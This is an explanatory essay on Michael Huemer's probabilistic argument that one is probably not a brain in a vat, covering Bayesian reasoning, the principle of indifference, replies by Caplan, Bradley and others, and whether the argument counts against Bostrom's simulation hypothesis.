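# Huemer's argument that you are probably not a brain in a vat, and whether it counts against the simulation argument

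## What does the skeptic argue, and how could probability answer it?

External-world skepticism is the view that our beliefs about the physical world lack justification. Its defenders usually start from a skeptical scenario, a possible situation in which everything appears as it does now but most of our beliefs in some broad area are false. René Descartes imagined a deceiving God. The most popular modern scenario is the brain in a vat, a disembodied brain whose experiences scientists produce with a computer. No experiment seems able to expose the deception, because the scientists could give the brain the experience of any result.

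This makes the scenario hard to refute. But in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis is improbable precisely because it could accommodate any experiences. If he is right, the same might be true of the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which relies on counting observers, offers that hypothesis as one of three possibilities.

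### The argument in eight steps

Call the ordinary view, that I am a normal person perceiving the real world, the real-world hypothesis. Huemer reconstructs the skeptic's reasoning as follows.

1. I have justification for believing the real-world hypothesis only if I have justification for rejecting the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis.
2. I have justification for rejecting the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis only if I have it a priori, that is, independently of experience, or if my sensory experiences are evidence against the hypothesis.
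3. I have no a priori justification for rejecting it.
4. The hypothesis predicts exactly the sensory experiences that I have.
5. When a hypothesis predicts a piece of evidence, that evidence does not count against it.
6. So my sensory experiences are no evidence against the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis (from 4 and 5).
7. So I have no justification for rejecting it (from 2, 3 and 6).
8. So I have no justification for believing the real-world hypothesis (from 1 and 7).

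The skeptic's argument is valid, so a reply has to deny one of its five premises. Huemer disputes premises 3 and 4. If the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis specifies only the mechanism that produces my experiences, premise 4 is false, and if it also specifies what those experiences are like, premise 3 is false. Premise 5 looks safer. Huemer suggests that a hypothesis "predicts" evidence when the evidence is more probable given the hypothesis than it is otherwise, and on that reading premise 5 follows from the probability axioms.

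The skeptic who argues this way claims that we have no good reason at all to reject the hypothesis that we are brains in vats. A more familiar skeptic demands certainty and argues that even a tiny chance of being a brain in a vat rules out knowledge. Huemer grants the tiny chance and finds it boring. Huemer's later essay *We Can Know* treats the dispute with that skeptic as largely about the English word "know". The 2016 paper also sets aside the global skeptic, who denies that any belief is justified, and the skeptic about the a priori. The second omission matters more than the paper's brief treatment suggests, because denying premise 3 amounts to claiming some a priori justification, and anyone who doubts that such justification exists will not accept that half of the reply.

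### What kind of probability?

The reply needs Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The prior probability of a hypothesis, P(H), is how probable it is before one considers the evidence. Its likelihood, P(E|H), is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. The name is unfortunate, as Huemer remarks, because a likelihood is a probability of the evidence and not of the hypothesis. The posterior probability, P(H|E), is how probable the hypothesis is once the evidence is in. For two competing hypotheses the theorem reads:

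P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = (P(H₁) / P(H₂)) × (P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂))

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose a friend in the next room draws a ticket at random from a box and calls out "seven". The box is either small, with tickets numbered 1 to 10, or large, with tickets numbered 1 to 1,000. You initially thought the large box was twice as probable, so the prior odds of small to large are 1 to 2. The likelihoods are 1/10 and 1/1,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. The posterior odds are therefore 50 to 1, and the small box now has a probability of about 98 percent. No number your friend could have called out would have ruled out the large box, but "seven" makes it much less probable because its probability was spread over a thousand numbers instead of ten.

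The odds form is also convenient because we only have to judge how the two priors compare, without putting a number on the prior probability of the real world.

We can work out probabilities for tickets by counting, but it is much less clear what "probable" means when the hypotheses are about the source of all experience. It can't mean frequency. Hasan (2017), in *In Defense of Rationalism about Abductive Inference*, points out that perceptual beliefs in a world run by a deceiving demon would all be false, so the frequency of true ones there would be zero, yet a non-skeptic wants to say that experience makes the real-world hypothesis probable even for the demon's victims. Personal degrees of belief are no better if they only have to obey the axioms of probability. Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, recalls Bertrand Russell's lunatic who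 believes he is a poached egg, and notes that someone who starts with crazy priors can end with crazy posteriors whatever the evidence.

Huemer relies on logical probability, a conception that John Maynard Keynes worked out in 1921. A logical probability measures how strongly one proposition supports another. This relation depends only on the two propositions, as entailment does, and Hasan describes entailment as the case where one proposition makes another probable to the highest possible degree. If such relations exist, our experiences support the real-world hypothesis to some definite or roughly definite degree, whatever anyone believes about it.

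### Indifference and the 100-mile journey

Assigning numbers under this conception requires a rule for cases where there is nothing to count. The traditional rule is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, defends it by arguing that if a logical probability measures how much reason one has to believe something, and one has no more reason to believe A than B and no more to believe B than A, then one has equal reason to believe each. That is close to a truism, though it assumes that reasons come in quantities.

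The trouble is that there is usually more than one way to list the possibilities. Sometimes one way is plainly silly. For example, you could say that a hidden playing card is a three, a four or something else, and that it is either a club or not, and conclude that the chance of it being the four of clubs is 1/6. But 1/52 is clearly the better answer. Now suppose we know only that a 100-mile car journey took between one and two hours. How probable is it that it took less than an hour and a half?

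If every duration is equally probable, the answer is 1/2, since an hour and a half is the midpoint of the range. But the same information implies that the average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour, and the journey took less than an hour and a half if the average speed was above 66⅔. Those speeds make up two thirds of the range, so if every speed is equally probable, the answer is 2/3. The two assumptions are incompatible because an even spread over speeds is an uneven spread over durations, with more of the probability on the short ones. Neither way of describing the journey is unreasonable, and many philosophers have concluded from cases like this one that the principle of indifference is inconsistent.

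Huemer (2009) answers that we should apply indifference to whatever does the explaining. Over a fixed distance, the car's speed causes the journey's duration, not the other way around, so we spread the probability evenly over speeds and get 2/3. This holds even though we define speed in terms of distance and time, because the rule concerns what explains what in the world, not which concept comes first. The rule counts causes as prior to their effects, earlier events as prior to later ones, and the parts of a thing as prior to the whole.

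The choice of which possibilities to treat as equally probable matters a good deal in answering a skeptic. Suppose a process yields either A or B each time it runs, and has yielded A 98 times in a row. If we began by giving every possible sequence of results the same probability, the probability of another A is still 1/2, and we have learned nothing from experience. If we began by giving every possible value of the underlying chance of A the same probability, the probability of another A is 99/100. Huemer (2009) favors assigning equal probabilities to the chances because the chances explain the results.

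Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, objects that this assumes that the chance stays the same over time. A skeptic can instead propose that the chance has been stable until now and will be zero from now on, which fits the 98 results equally well. Smithson also doubts that the rule covers every puzzle. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, the probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over side lengths, but 1/4 if we spread it evenly over face areas. It is not obvious that the length of a side explains the area of a face, or vice versa. Huemer (2009) concedes that the rule leaves some cases open. That seems right, but it means someone who applies indifference to brains in vats has to defend that application on its own merits.

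### The explanationist line, and a skeptic's use of indifference

Huemer lets explanation guide how he assigns probabilities, so his reply to the skeptic belongs to an older family called explanationist or abductivist. Its defenders argue that we may believe in the external world because it best explains our experience. Bradley traces the idea to John Locke. *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?* (Beebe 2017) quotes an early version, in which the skeptical alternative is possible but gives a less simple account of our lives than the common-sense one. The best-known recent defenders are Jonathan Vogel and Laurence BonJour, and Huemer credits a few pages of BonJour's 1985 book with an early form of the probabilistic argument.

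Most writers who take this approach appeal to virtues such as simplicity, which in Bayesian terms belong to the prior. Bradley does so explicitly, building the evidence into both hypotheses so that their likelihoods are equal and only the priors can favor one over the other. Bradley finds that the priors favor the real world only slightly. Huemer's version is distinctive because it begins with the likelihoods.

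Susanna Rinard uses the principle of indifference to argue against this whole family of replies to the skeptic. Cabrera (2020) sets out her argument in *Kevin McCain and Ted Poston's Best Explanations*, a critical notice of an essay collection. There are more ways the world could be in which my experiences mislead me than ways in which they don't. So if I spread my confidence evenly over the possibilities compatible with what I know for certain, I should be more confident that things are not as they seem than that they are, however well the real-world hypothesis explains my experiences.

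Rinard applies indifference to the possibilities that remain after one has had the experiences, while Huemer applies it beforehand and then takes the experiences into account through their likelihoods. The ticket example suggests that the order matters. After hearing "seven", you would be wrong to split your confidence evenly between the two boxes merely because both are still possible. Rinard could fairly reply that we know the chances for boxes of tickets but not for worlds. Whether that reply works depends on whether there are any probabilities before experience.

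### Are there a priori probabilities?

James Beebe has pressed this question hardest on the explanationists, though he is not hostile to them. Beebe (2009) argues in *The Abductivist Reply to Skepticism* that most versions of the reply fail and that those which appeal to a priori justification do better. Those versions need an account of a priori probability, and in Beebe's view BonJour's does not work. BonJour had proposed that worlds in which our ordinary ways of reasoning fail are rare among all possible worlds. But there are presumably infinitely many worlds of either kind, and a proportion within an infinite collection depends on the order in which its members are listed. Hasan illustrates this with whole numbers. Half of them are even in their usual order, but if one lists four odd numbers before each even one, the proportion settles at one in five, even though the list still includes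 every number. Beebe objects that the frequencies BonJour needs are undefined because possible worlds have no usual order.

This objection does not apply to logical probability, which is not a frequency, but an older one does. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 that he could not perceive the relations Keynes described, and he suspected that other people could not either, because they agreed so little about them. Richard Fumerton thinks such relations are just what a non-skeptic needs, but admits that he cannot perceive them either. Hasan replies that people do agree in simple cases, and that philosophers' disagreement about the nature of the relation is no more damaging than disagreement over theories of perception.

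Huemer's more direct argument is that without a priori probabilities, nobody could know any probabilities at all. For example, nobody observes that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, because a probability does not look or sound like anything. Someone might infer it from a long run of past flips, but the inference is good only if they have some justification for thinking that those flips support the conclusion. Since no run of flips entails the conclusion, the support must also be a matter of probability. Justification for that further claim cannot come from an infinite chain of inferences or from circular reasoning. So if any judgments of probability are justified, some are justified a priori.

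Collecting more data does not get around this, because what the data support depends on the probabilities one starts with. Huemer (2009) points out that someone who starts by treating all sequences of A and B as equally probable will disagree about the next result with someone who starts by treating all chances of A as equally probable. They will disagree after any number of trials, and will disagree more as the run of A's grows longer.

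The regress argument is good against a philosopher who accepts empirical probabilities but rejects a priori ones. It assumes that an inference gives justification only to someone who has some reason to think that the premises support the conclusion, and philosophers who care only whether a method of reasoning is reliable will not accept that. It also establishes less than the reply to skepticism requires, because even if there are some a priori probabilities, we may not be able to work out the ones that concern brains in vats.

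Kevin McCain (2019) argues in *In Defense of the Explanationist Response to Skepticism* that Beebe does not adequately support two claims about the explanationist reply to skepticism. The first is that only an a priori justification of explanatory reasoning can meet the serious objections to the reply. The second is that such a justification needs an account of a priori probability, which may not be available. If explanationists can manage without the a priori, that helps some of them, but not Huemer, whose version openly uses a priori probabilities. Huemer needs McCain's other conclusion, that the prospects for an account of these probabilities are better than Beebe allows.

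Huemer defends only the conditional claim that anyone who accepts this view of probability has a strong rebuttal to the skeptic. The skeptic can reject the view, or even refuse to assess probabilities altogether. But on Huemer's understanding of justification, that would be an odd way to defend premise 3 or premise 4. A person who cannot say how probable the external world is has not shown that it is improbable, and so has not shown that our belief in it lacks justification.

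## Why does Huemer think you are probably not a brain in a vat?

Huemer has different objections to a broad and a narrow version of the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis. The broad version is only that scientists are using a computer to stimulate a brain so that it has experiences of some kind. Huemer argues that this gives us almost no reason to expect the experiences we actually have. The narrow version adds what the experiences are like, or what the scientists want and are able to do. Huemer argues that this version is very improbable before we take our experiences into account.

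### A screen full of static

Suppose a computer fills a screen 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 pixels tall by choosing each pixel's color at random from about 16.7 million. There are about 10 to the power 7.2 million possible images. Huemer had a program make 200 of them and printed only one, because they all look alike. When he played them as a slide show at ten images a second, a viewer could tell that the picture was changing but could not recognize an image when it repeated. One of the possible images looks just like a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, but Huemer has no doubt that you could watch for the rest of your life and see only noise.

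The same point applies to human experience. A mind could have a vast number of different sequences of experiences, and almost all of them would be as meaningless as static. The broad hypothesis does not make any sequence more likely than another. If we therefore treat them all as equally probable, the chance that a brain in a vat has coherent experiences is practically zero. "Coherent" does not need a careful definition here, because an image is coherent in the relevant sense if it looks like a picture of something, and static clearly does not.

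If the pixels are random, any particular screen of static is exactly as improbable as a picture of the Eiffel Tower. Bradley makes the same point about lotteries, where the numbers 1 to 6 are as likely to come up as any other six. But a surprising result can still be evidence if a rival hypothesis makes it less surprising. If a friend tells you that the screen is showing a travel film, a picture of the Eiffel Tower is excellent evidence that your friend is right, and a screen of static is not. So besides the pixel example, the argument needs the premise that the real-world hypothesis leads us to expect coherent experiences.

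### What would the scientists want?

A better objection for the skeptic is that scientists would not choose a brain's experiences at random. If they want the brain to have coherent experiences and know how to produce them, it will have them, however rare such experiences are among all the possible ones. Huemer accepts this, and thinks it is more correct to apply indifference to the scientists than to the experiences, because the scientists' aims and abilities explain the experiences, just as a car's speed explains how long a journey takes. The question is then what share of possible scientists would give a brain experiences like ours.

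Huemer thinks very few scientists with a brain in a vat would give it a perfect imitation of a bland life in the early twenty-first century. They might want to give the brain pleasure or the sensation of purple, make a work of art or a comedy, train the brain in moral virtue, or try out what life could be like in their own future. Many of these purposes make more sense to him. A perfect imitation would also require equipment so good that the brain never noticed a hardware failure, a pause while the computer caught up, or an unfinished part of the virtual world. And the scientists would have to write an enormously complicated program without a single visible bug.

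Huemer does not estimate any of these probabilities, and the enormous number from the pixel example can't serve as an estimate. Purposes are hard to count, since "entertainment" could be one purpose or a thousand. We also can't just multiply the small chances of the right purpose, good enough equipment and enough skill, because these are probably correlated. People who set out to build a realistic world are more likely than others to get the equipment and skill they need.

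But the argument doesn't need such an extreme number. Suppose the vat and the real world start out equally probable, and the real world makes experiences of our general kind nearly certain. Then the probability of the real world rises to at least 99 percent if the chance that a vat would produce such experiences is no more than 1 in 99. A chance that low seems quite plausible, given how many other things one could do with a brain, though this is a judgment about imaginary scientists and not a calculation. Huemer adds that a skeptic who wants to apply indifference in a third way that does not favor the real world has to say what that way is.

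### Does the real world predict any better?

The skeptic can reply that the real-world hypothesis does not predict our experiences either. A being with reliable senses could be an octopus, or live on Mars or in the twenty-sixth century. Knowing only that you perceive a real world would not lead you to expect a table with a yellowish tablecloth.

Huemer agrees that the exact details of our experience are very improbable on any broad hypothesis. His case relies on general features instead: our experiences seem to represent lasting objects, and we notice no bugs or delays. We can separate the two by writing C for the fact that our experiences are coherent and E for our experiences in full detail. Since E includes C, for any hypothesis H:

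P(E|H) = P(C|H) × P(E|C and H)

The second factor is tiny for both hypotheses. But if coherent experiences are about as likely to include a yellowish tablecloth in a vat as in the real world, this factor is about the same for both hypotheses and cancels when we compare them. That leaves the first factor, which differs between them.

A cleverer version of the objection is that even coherence does not follow from reliable perception. If the properties of things changed at random from moment to moment, accurate perceptions of them would look like static. Huemer concedes this, and so adds to the real-world hypothesis that the world contains lasting objects that obey laws. This addition is fair because the skeptic needs it too. A brain, a vat and a computer are lasting objects, and they could not do their job in a world without laws. Given this shared assumption, someone who perceives the lasting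 objects should expect coherent experiences, but a brain in a vat should not, because its experiences do not correspond to the objects around it. For example, I can expect a real table to hold up a glass, but what an illusory table does depends on what the deceivers choose.

The prior probabilities also matter, but Huemer sees no reason to think the broad vat hypothesis is much more probable to begin with than the real-world hypothesis. He thinks the two are about equally simple and general, and that the real-world hypothesis is, if anything, more intuitive.

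### Why not just add that the experiences are coherent?

The skeptic can easily repair the vat hypothesis so that it predicts what we experience. The hypothesis could say that the scientists give the brain coherent experiences, it could list the experiences, including the tablecloth, or it could say that the scientists have perfect skills and have decided to simulate an ordinary life. Huemer compares these repairs to pushing down a bump in a rug, which then comes up somewhere else.

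To illustrate, suppose the broad vat hypothesis and the broad real-world hypothesis each have a prior probability of 1/10. Suppose also that the chance of coherent experiences is 1/1,000 in a vat and 1/2 in the real world.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of coherent experiences | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad vat | 1/10 | 1/1,000 | 1/10,000 |
| Vat, with coherent experiences | 1/10,000 | 1 | 1/10,000 |
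| Broad real world | 1/10 | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| Real world, with coherent experiences | 1/20 | 1 | 1/20 |

Adding "and the experiences are coherent" to the vat hypothesis makes its likelihood a thousand times higher and its prior a thousand times lower, so the real world is still 500 times as probable as the vat. Whatever the numbers, narrowing the hypothesis can't make it more probable, because the narrow hypothesis entails the broad one, and no evidence can make a claim more probable than something it entails. So if our experiences make the broad vat hypothesis improbable, every narrow version is at least as improbable.

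On the narrow reading, then, premise 3 of the skeptic's argument is false, because we do have an a priori reason to reject the hypothesis. One might doubt that a low probability is enough of a reason, since many people feel that you aren't justified in believing that your lottery ticket will lose, even though it almost certainly will. Huemer suggests that this is because you know that some ticket will win, and you have the same grounds for thinking that that ticket will lose. So you know that your grounds support a falsehood in at least one case. The vat hypothesis is different, because we don't know that any skeptical scenario is true. This seems right, though it is only one account of what is odd about lotteries.

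### Caplan's objection: lower, but why low?

The economist Bryan Caplan put a version of the skeptic's repair to Huemer in 2021, in a series of blog posts about Huemer's textbook *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*. In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club, Part 2*, Caplan asks why we shouldn't compare the real world with a simulation that scientists have copied from an existing real world. He admits that this sounds ad hoc, but points out that people are already trying to simulate the real world with virtual reality.

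In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, a post in the same series, Huemer answers that the added assumption lowers the prior by at least as much as it raises the likelihood. "They simulate the real world" is more specific than it may sound, because it requires a simulation with no glitches, made by people who want to reproduce ordinary life in a society much less advanced than their own.

Caplan replies, also in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, "Lower, definitely. But why 'low'?" He says that simulating reality is the main thing people do with brains in vats in fiction. He thinks everything depends on the real world having a high prior probability compared with the alternatives. In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club*, Huemer replies that writers choose perfect simulations because they make good stories, and that only a tiny range of the possible motives and abilities would lead scientists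 to make one.

Huemer is right that fiction can't tell us what was probable before we had any experience, since we also know about novels and virtual reality headsets from experience. But Caplan has found a weakness in the argument. If half of all possible vats would simulate ordinary life, the real world would be only about twice as probable as the vat, unless it also had a higher prior. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how small the share of such vats is, and Huemer supports his answer with a list of other things the scientists might want.

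Caplan also asks how much direct realism, Huemer's other reply to skepticism, differs from giving the real world a high prior. Direct realists hold that we may take things to be as they appear until we have a reason for doubt, a view Huemer defends again in Frances and Huemer (2024), *Can We Know Anything?*, a book-length debate. Huemer answers that someone who gave the real world a high prior should believe in it before having any experiences. He thinks direct realism is closer to giving a high prior to the claim that things are generally the way they appear, and that rationality may require us to do that. If so, we could reject the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis without knowing what the scientists would want, but we would no longer be using the argument of the 2016 paper.

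The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Evidential externalism as an antidote to skepticism?* that we have no choice but to answer the skeptic with a favorable prior, though doing so may seem suspicious. As with the run of A's, someone who has seen 112 black ravens and expects another must already give a higher prior probability to worlds in which the run continues. Schwarz argues that a bias against skeptical scenarios is no stranger than this, and that nobody can learn from experience without some bias of the kind. This is a good answer to someone who objects to all such biases, but it does not tell us how strong the bias against vats should be.

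### Bradley's layers of simulation

Bradley builds the evidence into both hypotheses, so he sets Huemer's likelihood argument aside. He grants that simpler worlds have higher prior probabilities, and asks how much this favors the real-world hypothesis.

The reason for favoring simplicity comes from Huemer's other work. Any subject has a simplest theory but no most complicated one, because you can always add something to a theory. Since the probabilities of all the theories have to add up to 1, they must eventually get smaller as the theories get more complicated. If it would also be arbitrary for probability to peak at some intermediate level of complexity, the simplest theory should be the most probable.

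Bradley applies this to skepticism by imagining layers. At level 1 there is one universe and nobody simulates anything. At level 2 someone in that universe creates a realistic simulation with deceived people in it. At level 3 those people create a simulation of their own, and so on without end. A second simulation in the same layer does not raise the level. Dreams inside dreams, or demons deceived by greater demons, can be layered in the same way. If only people in simulations are deceived, level 1 entails that I am not deceived. Level 1 also has the highest prior, so the real world is more probable than any single alternative.

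But because there are infinitely many levels, Bradley expects the gap in probability between the first two to be vanishingly small. He also says that all the simulated possibilities together are more probable than the real world.

This doesn't follow from a preference for simplicity alone. Level 1 has a probability of only 10 percent if each level is nine tenths as probable as the one before, but 90 percent if each is a tenth as probable. Under Bradley's principles, possibilities are roughly equally probable where there is no reason to favor one. This suggests that the probabilities decline slowly, but the principles don't fix the rate. The higher levels also contain people who are not deceived, so the combined probability of those levels is not the probability that I am deceived.

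Bradley's second argument is that complicated theories come in more versions. Suppose a simple theory and a complicated one each have a probability of 1/2, and the simple one has three versions while the complicated one has five. If each theory's probability is split equally among its versions, each simple version gets 1/6 and each complicated version gets 1/10. Similarly, one universe either obeys Newton's laws or doesn't, which makes two possibilities, but with two universes there are four. Having more versions makes each particular simulation story less probable. But the skeptic only needs some simulation story to be true, and the number of versions doesn't make that less probable.

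Huemer could answer that building the evidence into a hypothesis does not remove the likelihood argument. The prior probability of "I am in a vat and have precisely this evidence" is the prior probability that I am in a vat, multiplied by the probability of this evidence if I am. Bradley's levels reflect how many layers a world has, but not how unlikely it is that someone who could simulate anything would simulate a life like this one. Level 2 already requires a "realistic" simulation, and on Huemer's view most worlds in which someone stimulates a brain contain no such simulation. Building the evidence into the real-world hypothesis lowers its prior probability too, but by much less.

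Bradley allows for this answer. He says that his arguments can be combined with arguments from evidence, and that together they may justify believing in the real world. So he and Huemer disagree less than it first appears. Bradley gives a good reason to think that simplicity alone won't refute the skeptic, so it matters more whether Huemer is right about what the scientists would do.

### God, the planets and Copernicus

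Huemer thinks the same fault explains why we reject many theories that have nothing to do with skepticism. For example, Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses around the Sun, according to exact mathematical rules, and Isaac Newton showed that these rules follow from his laws of gravity and motion. A philosopher could have told Newton that perhaps God moves the planets by an act of will and happens to choose the paths that Kepler described. Even people who believed in such a God would have found this explanation ridiculous.

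If God moves the planets, he could have moved them in any way at all. Paths that fit Kepler's rules are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and God could also have followed the rules until some date and then stopped. So the theory gives almost no probability to what astronomers saw. A believer can improve the theory by saying what God wants, for example that a good God would make a good world. Huemer considers this a reasonable reply, but the evil in the world then counts against the theory.

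In *We Can Know*, Huemer says the problem with the vat hypothesis is that it can't be tested. No experience could refute it, he says, so none could support it either. This goes too far, because if coherent experiences make the vat hypothesis less probable, incoherent ones would make it more probable. Huemer himself told Caplan that we would have some evidence for the vat if our lives were as enjoyable as possible, or as beautiful as possible to an observer. The argument from likelihoods is better than the one from testability because it explains how evidence can count against a hypothesis without refuting it.

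If a skeptic proposed a strange mechanism that could produce only experiences more or less like ours, Huemer says we would probably take the theory seriously, but we would no longer call it skeptical. His example is Nicolaus Copernicus, who claimed that the Earth turns on its axis and travels around the Sun. This contradicted the experts and what anyone could apparently see by looking up, but it could not have explained just any observations. If the Earth and Mars go around the Sun at different speeds, Mars should sometimes seem to move backward across the sky, and it does. If it didn't, astronomers would have had a reason to reject the theory.

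A serious theory in this sense has to make our evidence fairly probable because of how its mechanism works, not just stipulate the evidence, as the narrow vat hypothesis does. But it can contradict any amount of common sense. A hypothesis on which most of our beliefs about the world are false could therefore count as serious, if it gave good reason to expect the deceivers to produce lives like ours.

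## Does the argument carry over to simulations?

Nick Bostrom's simulation argument seems to give a reason to expect that someone would produce lives like ours, which the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis lacks. People already build models of the past. If our descendants had vastly more powerful computers, they might simulate their own evolutionary history, or a variation on it, in such detail that the simulated people were conscious. Bostrom calls this an ancestor simulation. If there were enough ancestor simulations, most people with lives like ours would be sims, meaning conscious beings who exist within a simulation.

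### Three claims and a fraction

Bostrom published the argument in 2003, in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He assumes that a suitable computer program could be conscious, and concludes that at least one of three claims is true:

1. Humanity will very probably die out before it becomes "posthuman", which means roughly that it has the most powerful technology that physics allows.
2. Posthuman civilizations almost never run ancestor simulations in significant numbers.
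3. We are almost certainly sims.

Bostrom does not claim to know which of the three claims is true. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gives a "substantial probability" to the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we are sims, but declines to give a number. He remarks that many people find it obvious which claim is true, but they pick different ones.

The argument rests on a simple fraction. Suppose that a fraction f_P of civilizations at our stage become posthuman, that a fraction f_I of those are interested in running ancestor simulations, and that the interested ones run N of them each on average. If each simulation contains about as many people as lived in an unsimulated civilization before it became posthuman, there are f_P × f_I × N sims for every unsimulated person. The fraction of all these people who are sims is then:

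f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / ((f_P × f_I × N) + 1)

For example, if one civilization in ten becomes posthuman, one in ten of those is interested, and each interested civilization runs 1,000 simulations, the product is 10, and 10 out of every 11 people are sims. Bostrom expects N to be far larger than 1,000 because of the computing power a posthuman civilization would have. So unless f_P or f_I is very close to zero, f_sim is very close to one. The calculation assumes that civilizations that run many simulations had early populations of roughly the same size as those that don't. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki reported this gap in the argument in 2011 and offered two repairs. According to Bostrom's annotated bibliography, *The Simulation Argument*, each repair preserves the conclusion.

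We still need a step from the fraction of people who are sims to the probability that I am one. Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle: if a fraction x of the people with experiences like mine are sims, and I have no information about whether I am one of them, I should give probability x to being a sim. He compares this to having a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 30 percent of people have it and you haven't been tested, you should be 30 percent confident that you have it.

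Bostrom agrees that we could be living early on, before anyone has made any simulations, but answers this objection by pointing out that sims can't tell which generation they are in either. If most people with experiences like ours were sims, and everyone with such experiences guessed that they were early and unsimulated, most would be wrong.

The bland principle is a form of self-locating indifference, the rule that, within a given world, I should think myself equally likely to be any of the observers my evidence allows me to be. Huemer uses his principle of indifference to spread probability over the ways that scientists and their equipment could have been, whereas Bostrom spreads it over people in the same world. Someone could accept either principle and reject the other.

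### Why Bostrom thinks this is not the vat argument again

Unlike the skeptic, who begins with doubt and asks for a reason to stop doubting, Bostrom begins with what we already believe about the world and allows that we may be quite confident of it. He then argues that some of those beliefs, about physics and what future technology could do, give us empirical grounds for revising others. He means to make us more confident that at least one of the three claims is true, not agnostic about whether there is an external world.

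He also has no interest in the mere possibility that we are sims. If an infinite universe contains a few brains in vats, he says, perhaps we shouldn't give exactly zero probability to being one of them, but we have no reason for serious doubt as long as they are rare enough compared with brains in skulls. Evidence that the deceived, or the simulated, are in the majority would give us a reason.

So Huemer's reply to the skeptic does not directly refute Bostrom. Huemer disputed two premises, that we lack any a priori reason to reject the simulation hypothesis and that a bare claim about computers predicts our experiences, and Bostrom does not assert either of them. But if Huemer has shown that it is very improbable that anyone would simulate lives like ours, that might still make it improbable that we are sims.

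### What would extend, and what wouldn't

Neither Huemer's 2016 paper nor his reply to Caplan about simulations of the real world mentions Bostrom, but Huemer's argument is easy to extend to simulations. A computer that could simulate an ordinary life in our century could simulate almost anything else, so learning that I live in some simulation would give me little reason to expect this life. Adding that the simulators want to reproduce ordinary life would lower the hypothesis's prior probability, as a similar addition did for the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis.

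Schwarz makes a similar argument in *Are we living in a computer simulation?* He thinks that simulation scenarios have a low prior probability and that our evidence is somewhat less likely in them, because most programs that could generate a simulated subject would generate poorer and more chaotic experiences than ours. One might object that the people in charge would want coherent experiences, but Schwarz asks why we should assume that anyone is in charge. The computers could have arisen from random fluctuations of matter. Even if someone did build them, he sees no basis for views about the builders' aims before we have any evidence.

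That seems a good answer to someone who asks us to consider simulations in the abstract. It is less effective against Bostrom, who is talking about civilizations of people with ancestors, which start out like ours and later acquire powerful computers.

The simulators would also have much less trouble with equipment and programming than Huemer supposes. Bostrom doesn't think they would need to simulate every atom. They could leave out whatever nobody was looking at, and if someone noticed a mistake, they could edit that person's memory or rerun the simulation from an earlier point. He adds that our brains usually keep us from noticing that we are dreaming, even though dreams are full of anomalies. So even if few possible simulations are flawless, a civilization that could create conscious people could probably make a flawless one, or at least hide the flaws.

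Huemer also doubts that anyone would choose to simulate ordinary life. In Bostrom's formula, this doubt is a reason to think that f_I is small, and so to believe claim 2. If claim 2 is true, so is the simulation argument's conclusion that at least one of the three claims is true. Huemer's doubt can therefore count against the simulation hypothesis but not against the simulation argument.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) makes the same point in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replying to Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had asked why anyone would create many simulations of this kind. Chalmers's own version of the argument concludes that either we are probably sims or there are "sim blockers", conditions that would prevent most humanlike beings from being sims. A lack of motive is one such condition, but he doubts that motives are lacking. People run simulations today for science,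 engineering and prediction, and he expects similar reasons to apply if simulating whole universes becomes cheap, although ethics, expense or a lack of interest might outweigh them.

Some critics of the simulation hypothesis accept the three-way conclusion and argue openly for claim 2. Harris does this in *The simulation argument reconsidered*, and infers that the simulation argument gives little support to claim 3. Harris's reason, which differs from Huemer's, is that running simulations might put a civilization at risk of being shut down by its own simulators, which gives it a motive to abstain. Bostrom's comment on Harris in *The Simulation Argument*, which also applies to Huemer, is that nearly every civilization would have to abstain, since a tiny fraction of civilizations, or a few members of a civilization acting against its wider interests, could create enough ancestor simulations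 for most people like us to be sims.

Huemer's list of alternative purposes does not show that so few ordinary lives would be simulated. A civilization could run a billion simulations for pleasure and art and only a thousand of its own past. Ordinary lives would then be a tiny share of what it simulates, as Huemer suggests. But people in the simulations made for pleasure and art would not have experiences like mine, so I could rule out being in one of those billion. I would then be comparing the thousand simulated pasts with the one original.

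### A million simulations

A made-up example shows how the two considerations combine. Suppose there is one unsimulated history, in which people have lives like ours, and a million simulations, each with the same population. Most of the simulations are about something other than lives like ours. How many of the people with lives like ours are sims?

| Share of simulations with lives like ours | Expected number of such simulations | Sims with such lives for each unsimulated person |
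|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |

In the top row, Huemer is right that a simulation is very unlikely to contain lives like ours. But sims with such lives still outnumber unsimulated people by 1,000 to 1. In the bottom row, unsimulated people outnumber those sims by 1,000 to 1.

The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same results. Before I consider what my life is like, self-locating indifference puts the odds that I am a sim at a million to 1. In the top row, a life like mine is a thousand times less likely for a sim than for an unsimulated person, which brings the odds down to 1,000 to 1.

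Huemer could start from roughly even odds between the real world and the vat, so a chance of 1 in 99 was enough to make the real world 99 percent probable. With a million simulations, if we may count observers in this way, reaching 99 percent requires a share of about 1 in 99 million.

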